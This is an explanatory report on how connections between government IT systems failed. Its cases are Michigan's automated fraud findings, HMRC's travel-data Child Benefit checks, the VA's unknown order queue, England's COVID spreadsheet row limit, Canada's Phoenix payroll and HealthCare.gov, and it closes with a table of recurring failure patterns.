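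The US Department of Labor formally found in November 2015 that the automated fraud decisions broke federal regulations. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a later ruling in the same lawsuit, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that the agency's head of policy had not reviewed whether income spreading was legal. The policy head testified that he had recommended against the decision trees used for fraud findings, and that nobody acted on his advice. Michigan has since banned fraud findings that rest only on discrepancies identified by a computer. In January 2024 a state court approved a US$20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in a separate class action, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

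### Bookings read as emigration

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so it can keep paying people who have moved abroad. In 2025 it began a large exercise to find these people using travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains what went wrong.

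The Home Office searched for claimants who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. Its records came mainly from the passenger details that airlines submit before a journey, so they included people who booked a flight but never boarded. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that a child in one such family had a seizure at the departure gate. Britain does not currently collect border control data on people leaving, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold records of people entering.

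The matching also covered only flights. A family that flew to France and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. People in Northern Ireland who flew out and came back through the Republic of Ireland, across the land border, had the same problem. Other records were incorrect or belonged to someone else. The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a man who took a five-day holiday in Vienna, flew both ways through Heathrow, and received a letter stating that HMRC had no record of his return.

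The Home Office had told HMRC that the data could not establish where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working in Britain, which removed 527 of 4,183 cases (13%). HMRC then opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 and found 61% of them ineligible, a higher rate than in its other Child Benefit checks.

Before the full launch in August 2025, HMRC dropped the payroll check from the start of the process. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The period covered by the travel data also grew from 12 months to five years, which HMRC had not planned. HMRC noticed only after the launch, because the proportion of claimants that the Home Office matched had stayed about the same. With the longer period, some enquiries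 concerned children who had not yet been born when the parent was apparently abroad.

HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants as soon as it opened their cases, and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. People whose flights were to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, decided each suspension. As in Michigan, the data those staff used could not support their conclusion.

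By late July 2026, HMRC had found about 14,400 claimants eligible and about 9,300, or 39%, ineligible, according to a September letter from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), to Parliament's Treasury Committee. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people under enquiry were eligible. HMRC restored and backdated payments to the people it found eligible, and estimated that the exercise had saved £60 million.

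Both totals are uncertain. Once the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, which the auditors thought had probably lowered the standard of evidence. HMRC also ended the payments of people who did not reply, so some of the 9,300 may be eligible families who missed a letter. About 5,300 of the people HMRC cleared needed only a simplified version of the payroll check it had dropped.

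Interim figures were more misleading because HMRC could clear many eligible people quickly from payroll records, while most ineligible cases took until January or February to finish. At the end of November 2025, only 8% of closed cases were ineligible, but by February 41% were. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) repeats HMRC's statement that by January it had reinstated payments in over 70% of initial cases. The figures in the Marks letter suggest that this was a share of closed cases. The 13,100 people confirmed as eligible by then made up 72% of closed cases but only 55% of everyone whose payments HMRC had suspended.

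HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026. It now uses ferry and Channel Tunnel data, checks payroll records first, and gives claimants a month to reply before suspending payments. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650 of them. The claimant was ineligible in almost half of the closed cases, but that share could change substantially, as the early figure did in the first round.

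### Mismatches that no conversion can repair

Some misreadings are easy to fix once someone notices them. For example, a program can convert four-weekly pay to monthly pay by multiplying it by 13 and dividing by 12. No formula can fix others, because the data lacks the necessary information. An annual total doesn't show how much someone was paid in a particular fortnight, and a flight booking doesn't show whether the passenger boarded.

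An interface contract could have exposed Robodebt's mistake before anyone calculated a debt. It might have described the tax office's figure this way: "This is the total that one employer paid this person in a financial year. It does not show when the person earned it." If the department had been required to write down its own assumption about that figure, it would have had to say that people earn the same amount every fortnight. Many people on benefits do not, since losing a job is a common reason to claim.

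The only fix is to get the missing information from another source, which costs money and may not be possible. Michigan could ask employers for weekly wages, but employers often failed to supply them. HMRC's payroll check does not cover self-employed people, and the National Audit Office found that HMRC had not yet identified any other source that reliably improved its judgement of who lives in Britain.

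In all three countries, officials shifted much of that burden to claimants by treating the discrepancy as genuine until the person disproved it. Disproving it gets harder with time, because people lose payslips and old bank statements. Robodebt, which started in 2015, examined income from as far back as 2010, and MiDAS reopened claims from 2007. Marks told MPs that savings from the child benefit exercise would fall short of the original £350 million estimate, and that one proposal to make up the difference was to extend the period of travel data again. Under that proposal, HMRC would this time exclude absences from before the family's claim began.

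## How do records get lost between systems without an alarm?

Sometimes a record never reaches the second system and nobody on either side notices, as with the Michigan man whose faxed form went into a document store that the fraud software could not read. This is silent loss, in which the sending system reports success, the receiving system never gets the item, and nobody compares what was sent with what arrived. If a clinic receives only 45 of 50 referrals, its staff still have an ordinary day's work and no sign that five are missing.

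Two well-documented cases date from the autumn of 2020. An American hospital's new record system put doctors' orders in a list that staff did not know about, and an English health agency's spreadsheet ran out of rows. Both systems moved records by fixed rules, without AI.

### The unknown queue

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to more than 9 million veterans. Its old record system, VistA, has run for over 30 years. VA abandoned three attempts to modernise it before buying a commercial product from Cerner, which Oracle acquired in 2022, according to *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026), testimony to Congress by a director at its audit body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The first hospital to switch was the Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane, Washington, on 24 October 2020. The main account of what followed is *The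 New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), a report by VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General.

When clinicians in the new system order an X-ray or a follow-up appointment, they pick the location that should carry it out from a drop-down menu. Cerner had linked each kind of order to the locations able to receive it, but the menu also offered locations with no such link. If a clinician picked one of those, the system still let them sign the order and showed it as successfully entered. It then sent the order to a list called the unknown queue instead of to the clinic or laboratory, and did not warn the clinician. Hospital staff could not open the queue, and the inspectors found no evidence that Cerner had given VA usable information about it before the switch.

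Cerner built the queue as a safety net for orders that the system could not deliver. Every version of the product includes it, and customers had described problems with it on a Cerner help forum as early as 2014. The inspectors concluded that the queue worked as intended but that its design and operation led to patient harm, which makes this an interaction failure. The queue guaranteed that the system would keep undeliverable orders, on the assumption that somebody would read the list.

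The problem first surfaced when some patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. Four days after the switch, a radiology technician reported missing orders to Cerner, and the next day Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 of them. They included radiology orders that staff had retyped from VistA into the new system as part of the changeover.

Orders kept entering the queue after it was found. Between October 2020 and June 2021 the system failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders, 8,531 for radiology and 2,512 for other services. A Cerner employee had to send the hospital a daily list of these orders, and hospital staff cancelled each one and re-entered it with a location that worked.

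### How many patients came to harm

In June 2021 the Veterans Health Administration, the part of VA that runs its hospitals, began to check whether the delays had hurt anyone. Its reviewers made 1,286 assessments and found 149 cases of harm.

| Severity | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 2 | Permanent decrease in the body's functioning, disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care | A homeless patient at risk of suicide never got a four-week psychiatric follow-up, later called a crisis line and went into hospital |
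| Moderate | 52 | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care | A patient never got compression stockings and needed urgent care for swollen legs |
| Minor | 95 | No injury, longer stay or higher level of care | A patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for a clinic appointment |

Some of the cases classed as "minor" are worrying. When the diabetes patient saw a new doctor in April 2022, the diabetes was still uncontrolled and the patient had been newly diagnosed with kidney disease caused by it. The inspectors did not attribute the kidney disease to the missed appointment.

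The reviewers found harm in 11.6% of their assessments. That rate may not hold for all 11,000 orders, because they reviewed only about one in nine and the inspectors did not say the sample was random. The inspectors also relied on the health administration's data without verifying it independently. The work took staff about 1,050 hours, and hospital managers estimated another 165 hours to monitor the queue over the following six months.

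In December 2021 the health administration ranked the queue among the three most serious of 60 safety concerns about the new system. It scored each risk on severity, frequency and how easily someone could detect it, and rated this one "very difficult to detect", according to the VA Office of Inspector General.

### What VA's leaders disputed

Deputy Secretary Donald Remy accepted both of the inspectors' recommendations in July 2022 but complained of "material errors or omissions" in their draft. He blamed unfulfilled orders mainly on human error, such as data entry mistakes. The VA Office of Inspector General replied that the system had let clinicians sign invalid orders and had shown those orders as complete.

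Remy also proposed counting the orders that had gone unfilled under VistA, to give a fair comparison. An expert on the old system told the inspectors that VistA warns the clinician about an invalid order and does not let them sign it. A clinician who chose the wrong location in VistA could therefore quickly correct it, whereas the same mistake in the new system could leave a patient without an appointment. Remy's baseline would still have been useful, because orders could also go unanswered in VistA. In late September 2020, a nurse requested a compression stocking fitting for the patient shown in the table, and nobody had scheduled it when the hospital switched systems a month later. Staff entered the request again in December, and the new system sent it to the queue.

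The two sides also disagreed about the total. Remy wanted to exclude the radiology orders, arguing that they came from walk-in patients and did not represent missed care. That would leave 2,512 orders, which Remy attributed to a six-week lapse in which hospital staff did not work through the backlog and Cerner did not remind them. The inspectors' findings lend some support to this view, since radiology staff with the right access could see their unprocessed orders in a "virtual room" that one technician had discovered. The inspectors kept the radiology orders in the count because staff had to deal with each one. Leaving them out would lower the number of undelivered orders but would not remove the harm that the reviewers found.

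VA's leaders also said that the department had known about the queue, citing minutes of a January 2020 meeting and a workshop later that year. But the VA manager who had supposedly approved its use and that manager's supervisor both told the inspectors they had not known about it before the switch. VA could not produce the email that Cerner said recorded the approval.

The inspectors and the record programme disagreed most sharply over whether the problem still existed. On 23 June 2022 the head of the programme told the inspectors that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had run their own report that morning and found 522 orders across six medical centres. Remy's letter, sent two weeks later, partly explains the difference. It gives 28 as the May average for the Spokane hospital alone, and puts that hospital's queue on the day of the meeting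 at five. The figures of 28 and 522 may both have been correct, but anyone who saw only the Spokane figure would have thought the problem nearly solved while some 500 orders waited elsewhere.

Remy reported that hospital leaders in the region wanted to keep the unknown queue because they found it useful now that they knew how to use it. Their view was reasonable, because the queue set a bad medical order aside and let the rest through, as the panel on the NATS failure later wanted for flight plans. Until May 2020, the queue was not switched on in the version of the product that VA shares with the military, and the inspectors questioned what had happened to undeliverable orders before then. But the queue sent no message to the person who had placed the order, and no one at the hospital was responsible for checking it.

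### Where the rollout stands in 2026

Cerner removed the unlinked locations from the menu in September 2021 and added a warning for clinicians in February 2022. From March 2022, VA could print its own list of queued orders. These changes reduced the problem but did not end it, as the 522 orders in June showed. That July, Case (2022) told Congress in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* that Oracle Cerner's leaders had confirmed that further updates were needed.

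The VA Office of Inspector General recommended that VA review why Cerner had not told the department about the queue, and closed that recommendation in September 2022 as "not implemented". It closed a second recommendation, to evaluate the queue and the fixes, as implemented in February 2023.

VA paused the rollout in April 2023 because veterans and clinicians were still reporting that the system fell short, and made only one exception before 2026. It then switched 13 medical centres to the system in six months and plans to switch 26 more in 2027, according to GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (updated November 2026). VA officials told GAO that the four Michigan centres were generally meeting their performance targets, though a staff satisfaction survey was unfinished. The department has said it fixed "hundreds of problems" from the early sites, Healthcare Dive reported. In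 May, VA Secretary Doug Collins acknowledged that those sites still had difficulties, according to Nextgov's *EHR restart was ‘phenomenal’ despite persistent challenges at initial sites* (2026).

It is unclear whether orders still go missing. The inspectors warned in 2022 that every hospital adopting the system would need staff to watch the queue, and Harris gave no count of queued orders in the September testimony. As of August 2026, VA had no plans for an independent operational assessment, in which outsiders check how well the system works for staff in real hospitals. *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system* (Graham, 2026) reports that the association has asked for independent patient safety reviews before any more sites switch. In Congress, Baumgartner (2026) asked VA in August how it would resolve recommendations that the inspectors had closed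 as "not implemented".

Outside the queue, the new system also cancelled some future medication orders without notifying the prescriber, as Case told Congress. When a veteran in the Columbus area missed an appointment in 2022, the system failed to add him to the no-show list that would have prompted staff to rebook him and check on him. His health worsened and he later died, according to Donovan Smith and Butler in *VA staff flag dangerous errors ahead of new health records expansion*, a newspaper investigation from late 2025. The reporters obtained VA figures that link the new system to 4,601 cases of harm of all kinds. A VA spokesman disputed this total, saying that more than 99% of the cases involved no actual harm and that managers had told staff to flag every potential issue.

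### Cases beyond the last row

In autumn 2020 NHS Test and Trace, England's COVID-19 testing and tracing service, was sending files of positive results to Public Health England, then the national public health agency. The agency's automated process added the results to the official case figures and referred the cases to contact tracers, who ask infected people whom they have recently been near. The process used Excel, which limits the number of rows in a sheet. In late September some files reached that limit, and the process cut off the cases that did not fit.

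It left out 15,841 cases between 25 September and 2 October. This was around 15 to 20% of all cases, according to Fetzer and Graeber's *Does Contact Tracing Work?* The agency's interim chief executive said in a statement quoted by Behr that the agency identified the fault overnight on Friday 2 October. By 1am on Saturday, it had passed all the outstanding cases to the tracers, Computer Weekly reported.

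By then the oldest cases were about a week late. Officials thanked the tracers for extra work over the weekend, according to the Strathspey Herald's *Failure to record thousands of confirmed Covid-19 cases branded ‘shambolic’*. By Monday afternoon, tracers still had not asked around half of the people affected for their contacts, according to a BBC story archived by News Sniffer. Experts advise reaching contacts within 48 hours. According to Medical Xpress (2020), Paul Hunter, a professor of medicine at the University of East Anglia, told reporters that tracing could reduce transmission only if results moved quickly.

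The published figures were too low for a week, then too high when the late cases were added, which produced a record daily total. Officials said the error had not affected the basis for decisions about local restrictions.

Fetzer and Graeber used the error to study whether contact tracing works. They treated the differences in tracing that it caused as close to random. If the delays were concentrated in places where outbreaks were already going to grow faster, their estimate of the error's effect would include infections that would have happened anyway.

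### A limit, a default and no count

Each system had a limit that most records never ran into. In the hospital, an order could reach a location only if Cerner had linked the two. The spreadsheet could hold only so many records. Limits like these are unavoidable, and VistA had its own rules about which orders were valid.

Whether the problem was noticed depended on how the system responded at the limit. VistA refused the order while the clinician was still at the screen and could correct it. The new system accepted the order and the spreadsheet process accepted the file, and in both cases work carried on as normal. But refusing an order interrupts a busy clinician, and rejecting an entire file because of its last few hundred rows would have delayed every case in it.

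Finally, nobody counted the orders at the receiving end. Suppose clinicians sign 1,000 orders in a day and the clinics' and laboratories' lists show 960 new ones. Anyone who compares the two totals can see that 40 are missing, even if they have never heard of an unknown queue or a row limit. Comparing totals is a simple form of *reconciliation*, which means checking the records sent against the records received and acted on.

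The count of records sent has to come from the sender. Public Health England published a daily count of cases, but it included only those that had come through its own loading process, so it missed every case the process had dropped. The Spokane average of 28 was similarly limited as a measure of the whole programme because it covered only one hospital.

Without such a count, finding a lost record depends on someone expecting to hear about it. Patients in Spokane knew that a doctor had ordered a scan, so they could ask why nobody had called. People who had unknowingly sat near someone with COVID-19 were not expecting a contact tracer to call, so they had no reason to ask why nobody had.

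## Why do failures cluster when an old system is replaced?

On the day an organisation replaces an old system, it starts using many new connections between systems at once. It also stops using the old system, and it may already have let go the people who ran it. The Spokane hospital found its missing orders five days after switching record systems, and Michigan's false fraud findings came from the system that had replaced its mainframe.

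Canada's federal payroll system is the most thoroughly audited example of both problems. HealthCare.gov, the American health insurance website, had trouble with its new connections even though it did not replace an older system. Neither system used AI when it failed.

### What an organisation loses when it switches

Staff who convert four-weekly pay before typing it in are working around a limit of their system, and they may work around late information too. Suppose a personnel office usually sends a new employee's details a week after the person starts, and a pay clerk adds the missing pay to the next payment. The written rule says that people are paid from their first day, so someone who builds a replacement system from that rule may assume that the details arrive on the first day too.

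When a clerk notices an odd overtime figure, calls the manager and corrects it before payday, the only trace may be a correct payslip. A business case includes the clerk's salary as a cost but leaves out the errors the clerk prevented, so cutting the job can look like an easy saving. Britain's tax authority dropped its payroll check on Child Benefit claimants when it could not get experienced staff.

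Checks built into old software can disappear too, as NATS's check for nonsensical routes and VistA's block on invalid orders did. If nobody wrote a check into the new system's specification, tests against that specification will miss its absence. A *parallel run*, which compares the old and new systems' results on the same cases, is more likely to find it.

### Canada's plan for its payroll

In 2009 the Canadian government began replacing a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada examined the new system, Phoenix, in two reports. *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) covers what happened after Phoenix went live, and *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) covers how officials came to launch it.

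When an employee's pay changed, for example because of a promotion, their department entered the change in its own personnel system. A pay advisor then entered further data in the pay system, which calculated the amount. Finally, the department reviewed and authorised the pay.

Under the old system, about 2,000 pay advisors did many of these steps by hand, each for their own department. They also answered employees' questions and corrected errors. Public Services and Procurement Canada, which ran the project, expected to save about C$70 million a year, mostly by employing fewer advisors. By early 2016, it had replaced about 1,200 advisor posts in 46 departments with 460 advisors and 90 support staff at a new pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Many experienced advisors did not move there, so many of the centre's staff were new to the job.

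The plan depended on each advisor handling more than twice as many files. Before the change, advisors handled an average of 184 employees' files each. The department expected them to handle 200 after the move to Miramichi and 400 once Phoenix was running. In July 2015, it learned that the Miramichi advisors could manage only about 150 each. The centre could therefore handle about 69,000 files, but it already had 92,000. The department then sent it another 92,000, which brought the load to 400 files per advisor.

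Phoenix was a version of PeopleSoft, a commercial product, that IBM adapted for the government. It had to apply more than 80,000 pay rules from over 105 union agreements and other contracts, and exchange data with 34 separate personnel systems. The department added more than 200 custom programs to do this.

### What the project cut

In 2012 IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost C$274 million to build and introduce, but the government had approved C$155 million in 2009. The three executives in charge did not consider asking for more money and worked with IBM to fit the project to the budget. They assigned fewer people to it, left some functions untested and cut the gap between the two launch dates from seven months to two.

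The executives also removed or postponed more than 100 pay functions, including the ability to process retroactive pay, which employees receive when a change takes effect before anyone enters it. They planned to add the missing functions after all 101 departments had moved to Phoenix, so pay advisors would have to cover the gaps by hand when there were fewest advisors.

The auditors later checked 111 of the 984 functions that the department had scheduled for launch. Thirty were missing. Of the other 81, 20% had failed their tests, and the department had not retested them. The missing and failed functions together were about four in ten of those checked.

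Nobody tested Phoenix as a whole system before launch. The department never finished the final round of testing by pay advisors, and departments that took part told the auditors that the criteria for passing were unclear. It had also planned to pilot Phoenix in one department while the old system kept paying people. Executives cancelled the pilot in June 2015 because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects, and because rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch.

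Departments warned of problems with the connections before the launch. In January 2016, they reported on their readiness checklists that data from their personnel systems did not match the data in Phoenix. They also reported errors in the records transferred from the old pay system, which put hundreds of employees at risk of getting the wrong pay or none. The project's summary of those checklists still rated departments as ready, and officials could not explain to the auditors how they had calculated some of its measures.

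In February the consulting firm Gartner, which another government body had hired, advised starting with a few departments that had simpler pay and running the old and new systems in parallel. The Phoenix executives did not consider this advice before the launch. Following it would also have been difficult by then. In January, officials had told senior civil servants that there was not enough money or enough pay advisors to keep the old system running. The government had cut the staff it needed to fall back on the old system before it knew whether the new one worked.

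### Errors that made more work

Phoenix went live in 34 departments on 24 February 2016 and in the other 67 on 21 April. The auditors counted the requests waiting at the Miramichi centre, which ranged from changes of address to corrections of wrong payments.

| Date | Outstanding pay requests | Employees affected |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 41,774 | 15,480 |
| January 2016 | 95,589 | 35,912 |
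| April 2016 | 206,223 | 72,182 |
| June 2017 | 494,534 | 152,517 |

The queue more than doubled in the year before Phoenix started, so the software cannot have caused all of it. Some of the growth came from departments still transferring their files to Miramichi, and the auditors also found that centralising the work had lengthened the queue. Together, these problems caused widespread pay errors. In a sample of employees from across the government, 62% were paid incorrectly at least once in the 2016–17 financial year. By June 2017, departments estimated that they owed 51,000 people C$228 million, and that 59,000 people owed the government C$295 million.

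One cause was that Phoenix was set up for departments to enter pay changes as they happened, including a new employee's details on the first day of work. Departments had always sent these requests afterwards and continued to do so, submitting new employees' details an average of 8 to 10 days after they started. Each late entry could require retroactive pay, which Phoenix could not yet process. Acting pay, for people temporarily doing a more senior job, made up about a quarter of outstanding requests. The department added automatic processing for it in March 2017, but 40% of these requests still needed some manual work.

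Another cause was a fault that nobody had found before launch. Entering certain data while Phoenix was calculating pay produced errors, so the department locked users out of parts of the system during the calculation. This shut pay advisors out for about five working days in every ten. Departments also had less time to review pay before it went out. They often learned at the last minute when the system would be open and had to check pay in the evening or at weekends.

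Missed errors then came back as new requests and joined the same queue. The lockout prevented one kind of error, but it also weakened the check that caught the others and halved the time advisors had to work on the backlog. This resembles the NATS loop, although here the lockout was a workaround for a defect.

The department at first attributed many of the problems to employees, managers and pay advisors who did not understand how to enter information. By January 2017 it accepted that the causes were more complex. Late entries did cause errors, but the department had also chosen software that could not handle them. The department did not begin to analyse the 200 custom programs until March 2017, and it had analysed six by the end of June.

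Two agencies avoided some of the problems by keeping older software. Phoenix could not automatically apply the complex shift rules covering almost 10% of federal employees, so the prison service adapted its existing system for shift work to send data to Phoenix. Statistics Canada used its existing system to pay temporary staff on the 2016 census.

The government hired or reassigned nearly 1,400 people to deal with pay problems, more than the 1,200 posts it had eliminated. It expected to spend C$540 million over three years on fixes. The auditors thought this would not be enough to produce the efficient system the government had planned.

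### Queensland's payroll

An earlier payroll failure in Australia might have served as a warning. In March 2010, Queensland Health, a government department, introduced a new payroll and personnel system for 78,000 employees, and many soon received the wrong pay. The recovery took more than 1,000 staff and contractors and cost over C$1.2 billion, according to a case study in the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's 2017 report. That is about C$15,000 per employee.

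The auditors used Queensland as an example of good management after a failure. It had a clear structure for making decisions and a comprehensive plan within four months, whereas Canada still had no comprehensive structure after 16 months. But the case study relies on information from Queensland Health itself, and seven years later the department was still dealing with problems from the launch. Good organisation may have shortened the recovery, but it was still expensive.

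### The backlog and the next replacement

Canada now plans to replace Phoenix with a system called Dayforce. *Modernizing the Pay System* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2026) reports that 233,653 transactions affecting 133,619 people were outstanding at the pay centre on 30 September 2025. About two-thirds of the transactions were more than a year old, and 7% were over six years old.

The figure is less than half the number of requests in June 2017, but the 2026 backlog covers only transactions that had missed their processing deadline, whereas the earlier count included every request still open. The backlog has fallen since April 2023, when it stood at 410,270, and it shrank by almost 73,000 between April and September 2025 alone. At that pace it would disappear in the spring of 2027, but older transactions take more work, and job cuts in the public service could create new transactions.

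If departments move to the new system before the backlog is cleared, wrong salaries and missing promotions could carry over. Public Services and Procurement Canada has therefore focused on clearing the backlog for the first departments due to switch. In the same six months, it cut its own backlog by 44% and that of Shared Services Canada, the government's IT agency, by 61%, compared with 21% for all other departments. The auditors found that it had not fully assessed whether this focus would leave departments in later groups worse off.

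Dayforce would remove some connections, because it is meant to replace 30 personnel systems as well as Phoenix. The pay rules are harder to simplify. An official study of Phoenix concluded that the government should have simplified them before building anything. In 2022, the Treasury Board Secretariat, which negotiates with the unions, identified four more areas to simplify, including acting pay. By September 2025, it had made a proposal on only one of them and had not reached agreement with the unions. The project has therefore ordered three custom extensions so that Dayforce can apply the existing rules, at an estimated cost of almost C$4 million a year. This avoids a delay, but customisation was one of the things that made Phoenix complicated.

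In January 2026, the department also brought forward its target for moving every department from 2034 to March 2031, partly to limit the cost and complexity of operating two pay systems for so long. The two systems would mostly pay different departments, so this is not a parallel run, in which both calculate the same person's pay. Operating both still gives the project time to fix a problem in one group before the next group moves. The auditors warned that the shorter schedule could leave less time to test and stabilise Dayforce, clear the backlog and train staff.

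The situation is still better than before Phoenix. The first group has only three departments and should switch in 2027. The auditors concluded that officials were managing the project in a way that could deliver accurate pay, though they did not examine the testing or development of the software. In July, Hogan (2026), in *Opening Statement of Karen Hogan, Auditor General of Canada*, told a parliamentary committee that there was still an opportunity to address the risks because the project was in its planning phase.

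### HealthCare.gov and its missing integrator

HealthCare.gov opened on 1 October 2013 to let people in 36 American states compare and buy private health insurance and apply for help with the cost. An earlier site of the same name, which only let people browse plans, had worked well. It had taken three months to build, and staff later said this may have led them to underestimate the full version.

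The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the largest public health insurance programmes, managed the project. In *Healthcare.gov* (2014), GAO found that CMS had begun the work without effective planning or oversight. The fullest account of what went wrong is a 2016 case study by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's internal watchdog, which interviewed 86 people and searched about 2.5 million documents.

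CMS divided the work among 60 contracts. CGI Federal built the core of the marketplace, which determined people's eligibility and enrolled them. QSSI built the account system visitors used to log in, and a data hub that sent questions to other agencies, such as the tax authority, and returned the answers. Terremark supplied most of the computing capacity.

An *integrator* is the body that connects the parts and makes sure the teams building them know what the others are doing. CMS's technical leaders believed their agency was already doing this job. But few people at CMS had experience integrating a project of this size, and the agency had not set out what the job involved. Staff named four different divisions when the inspectors asked which one led the project. CMS received 18 documented warnings about the project between July 2011 and July 2013, but senior officials and technical staff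 did not always see the same ones.

The login system shows what could go wrong without an integrator. QSSI believed that a planned feature called the "anonymous shopper" would let people look at insurance plans without creating an account. CMS postponed the feature shortly before launch, so everyone had to go through the login system, and QSSI had planned for too few users. CMS officials later said that the feature would have required an account anyway. The name had misled QSSI, and nobody had the job of checking that the company understood the feature.

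An *end-to-end test*, which follows a case through every connected system to the final outcome, might have exposed that misunderstanding. CMS never completed one because the parts arrived too late, and one technical official described the launch as a test. Policy decisions continued into 2013 and delayed the software, but CMS treated the launch date as fixed. Some staff wrongly believed that the law required the site to open on 1 October, when it required insurance coverage to begin by 1 January.

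About 250,000 people were on the site at once on the first day, five times as many as CMS had expected. The site began to fail within two hours, and only six people applied and chose a plan that day.

High demand contributed to the failure, but the core system also had serious faults, including operations that sent more than 100 requests to a database when one or two should have been enough. The login failure hid these faults because programmers had to use the same login system to find them. Each contractor could monitor only its own part, and the teams worked from separate command centres. One engineer recalled that the team often learned from CNN whether the site was working.

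### How the site recovered

CMS decided to repair the existing code because starting again would have taken too long. In late October, the government appointed a new head of the repair effort and brought in engineers from technology companies. CMS hired QSSI as the integrator and moved the work to a single operations centre, where government staff and contractors worked in mixed teams. Policy staff sat with the programmers so they could explain what a function was supposed to do. New monitoring tools let staff see the whole site, and a board that had often cancelled its meetings before the launch now met daily to prioritise changes.

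CMS also bought more capacity and commissioned a separate login system as a backup. When the site was full, new visitors went to an online waiting room and could ask for an email when there was space. The site was working 42% of the time in early November and over 90% of the time by the end of the month. About 1.2 million people had chosen a plan by late December, and 5.4 million had by the end of the first enrolment period.

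CMS made so many changes within a few weeks that it is difficult to say which helped most. The inspectors relied heavily on interviews with participants, who may have given more credit to teamwork than to extra servers. The participants did agree that hiring an integrator had helped project leaders find and fix problems faster. According to Federal Times (2015), the health department's inspectors had also recommended that CMS consider appointing a lead integrator for complex projects, and the agency accepted the advice.

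Before the next enrolment period, CMS reduced the number of planned features, tested more extensively and held back new features that were not ready. In January 2014, it replaced CGI Federal with Accenture under a contract worth US$91 million. GAO told Congress that by June the contract's cost had risen to more than US$175 million, partly because of new requirements, and that important functions were still missing.

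Some of the missing functions involved connections that visitors could not see. When an applicant's income, citizenship or Social Security number did not match another agency's records, the marketplace recorded an inconsistency for someone to resolve. By February 2014, when the website was working for most visitors, there were 2.9 million inconsistencies. CMS could not resolve about 2.6 million of them because its computers did not yet have the necessary software, and it kept the documents applicants had sent in until the software was ready.

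## Which failure patterns recur across audit reports, and how good is the evidence?

HealthCare.gov, Phoenix and the veterans' hospital in Spokane had different suppliers and did different jobs, but some faults appear in more than one of them. Six patterns recur across audits and inquiries into these and similar services.

| Pattern | Definition | Visible sign | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched meaning | One system gives another's data a meaning that it does not have | Values look normal, but people dispute the results and often win | Robodebt; Michigan's fraud findings; HMRC's travel data; NATS in 2023 |
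| Silent loss | A record leaves one system, nobody acts on it in the next, and no alarm sounds | Totals sent and received differ, or people ask about something that never came | VA's unknown queue; England's COVID-19 spreadsheet; Michigan's faxed form |
| Lost informal corrections | A change removes a fix or check that staff or old software used to make, and nothing replaces it | Backlogs, disputes and workarounds grow after the change | Phoenix; HMRC's dropped payroll check; NATS's lost route check; VistA's block on invalid orders |
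| One fault stopping everything | A single record or component halts the service for everyone | The whole service stops at once, and a restart may not help | NATS in 2023; HealthCare.gov's login system |
| Testing squeezed by a fixed date | Managers cut or skip tests to keep a launch date | Cancelled pilots, postponed functions, failed tests that nobody reruns | Phoenix; HealthCare.gov |
| No owner of the whole service | Nobody has both the job and the authority to make the connected parts work together | Officials disagree about who is in charge, and each supplier sees only its own part | HealthCare.gov; VA's unknown queue |

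Mismatched meaning, silent loss, lost corrections and a fault that stops everything are ways an error can reach people. Squeezed testing and a missing owner help explain why nobody caught the error before it did. One service can therefore appear in several rows, and the whole table covers eight services in four countries.

The evidence is firmest for mismatched meaning and silent loss, because in several of those cases someone later counted the errors, as Michigan did with its fraud findings and English health officials did with the dropped cases. The effect of a missing owner is much harder to isolate, since HealthCare.gov got its integrator while many other repairs were being made.

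### Reports that cover many programmes

A list of patterns drawn from famous failures may not apply to other failures, so it needs checking against broader reports. GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025) draws on its reviews since 2010 of US federal agencies, which together spend more than $100 billion a year on IT. GAO groups the agencies' problems under three headings: overseeing all their systems together, buying and developing systems well (including managing requirements and testing), and having enough skilled people.

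All three are management problems, so they support the rows on testing and ownership more than the others. Several of GAO's examples concern agencies that lacked an overview of their systems. The US health department had no complete list of the systems it used for pandemic data. GAO and the department's agencies counted 99, and one office ran two that collected similar COVID-19 figures. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, plans for six of nine projects to modernise old systems left out what would happen to the old systems. Staff cannot know which connections will be temporary if nobody has decided when the old system will be retired.

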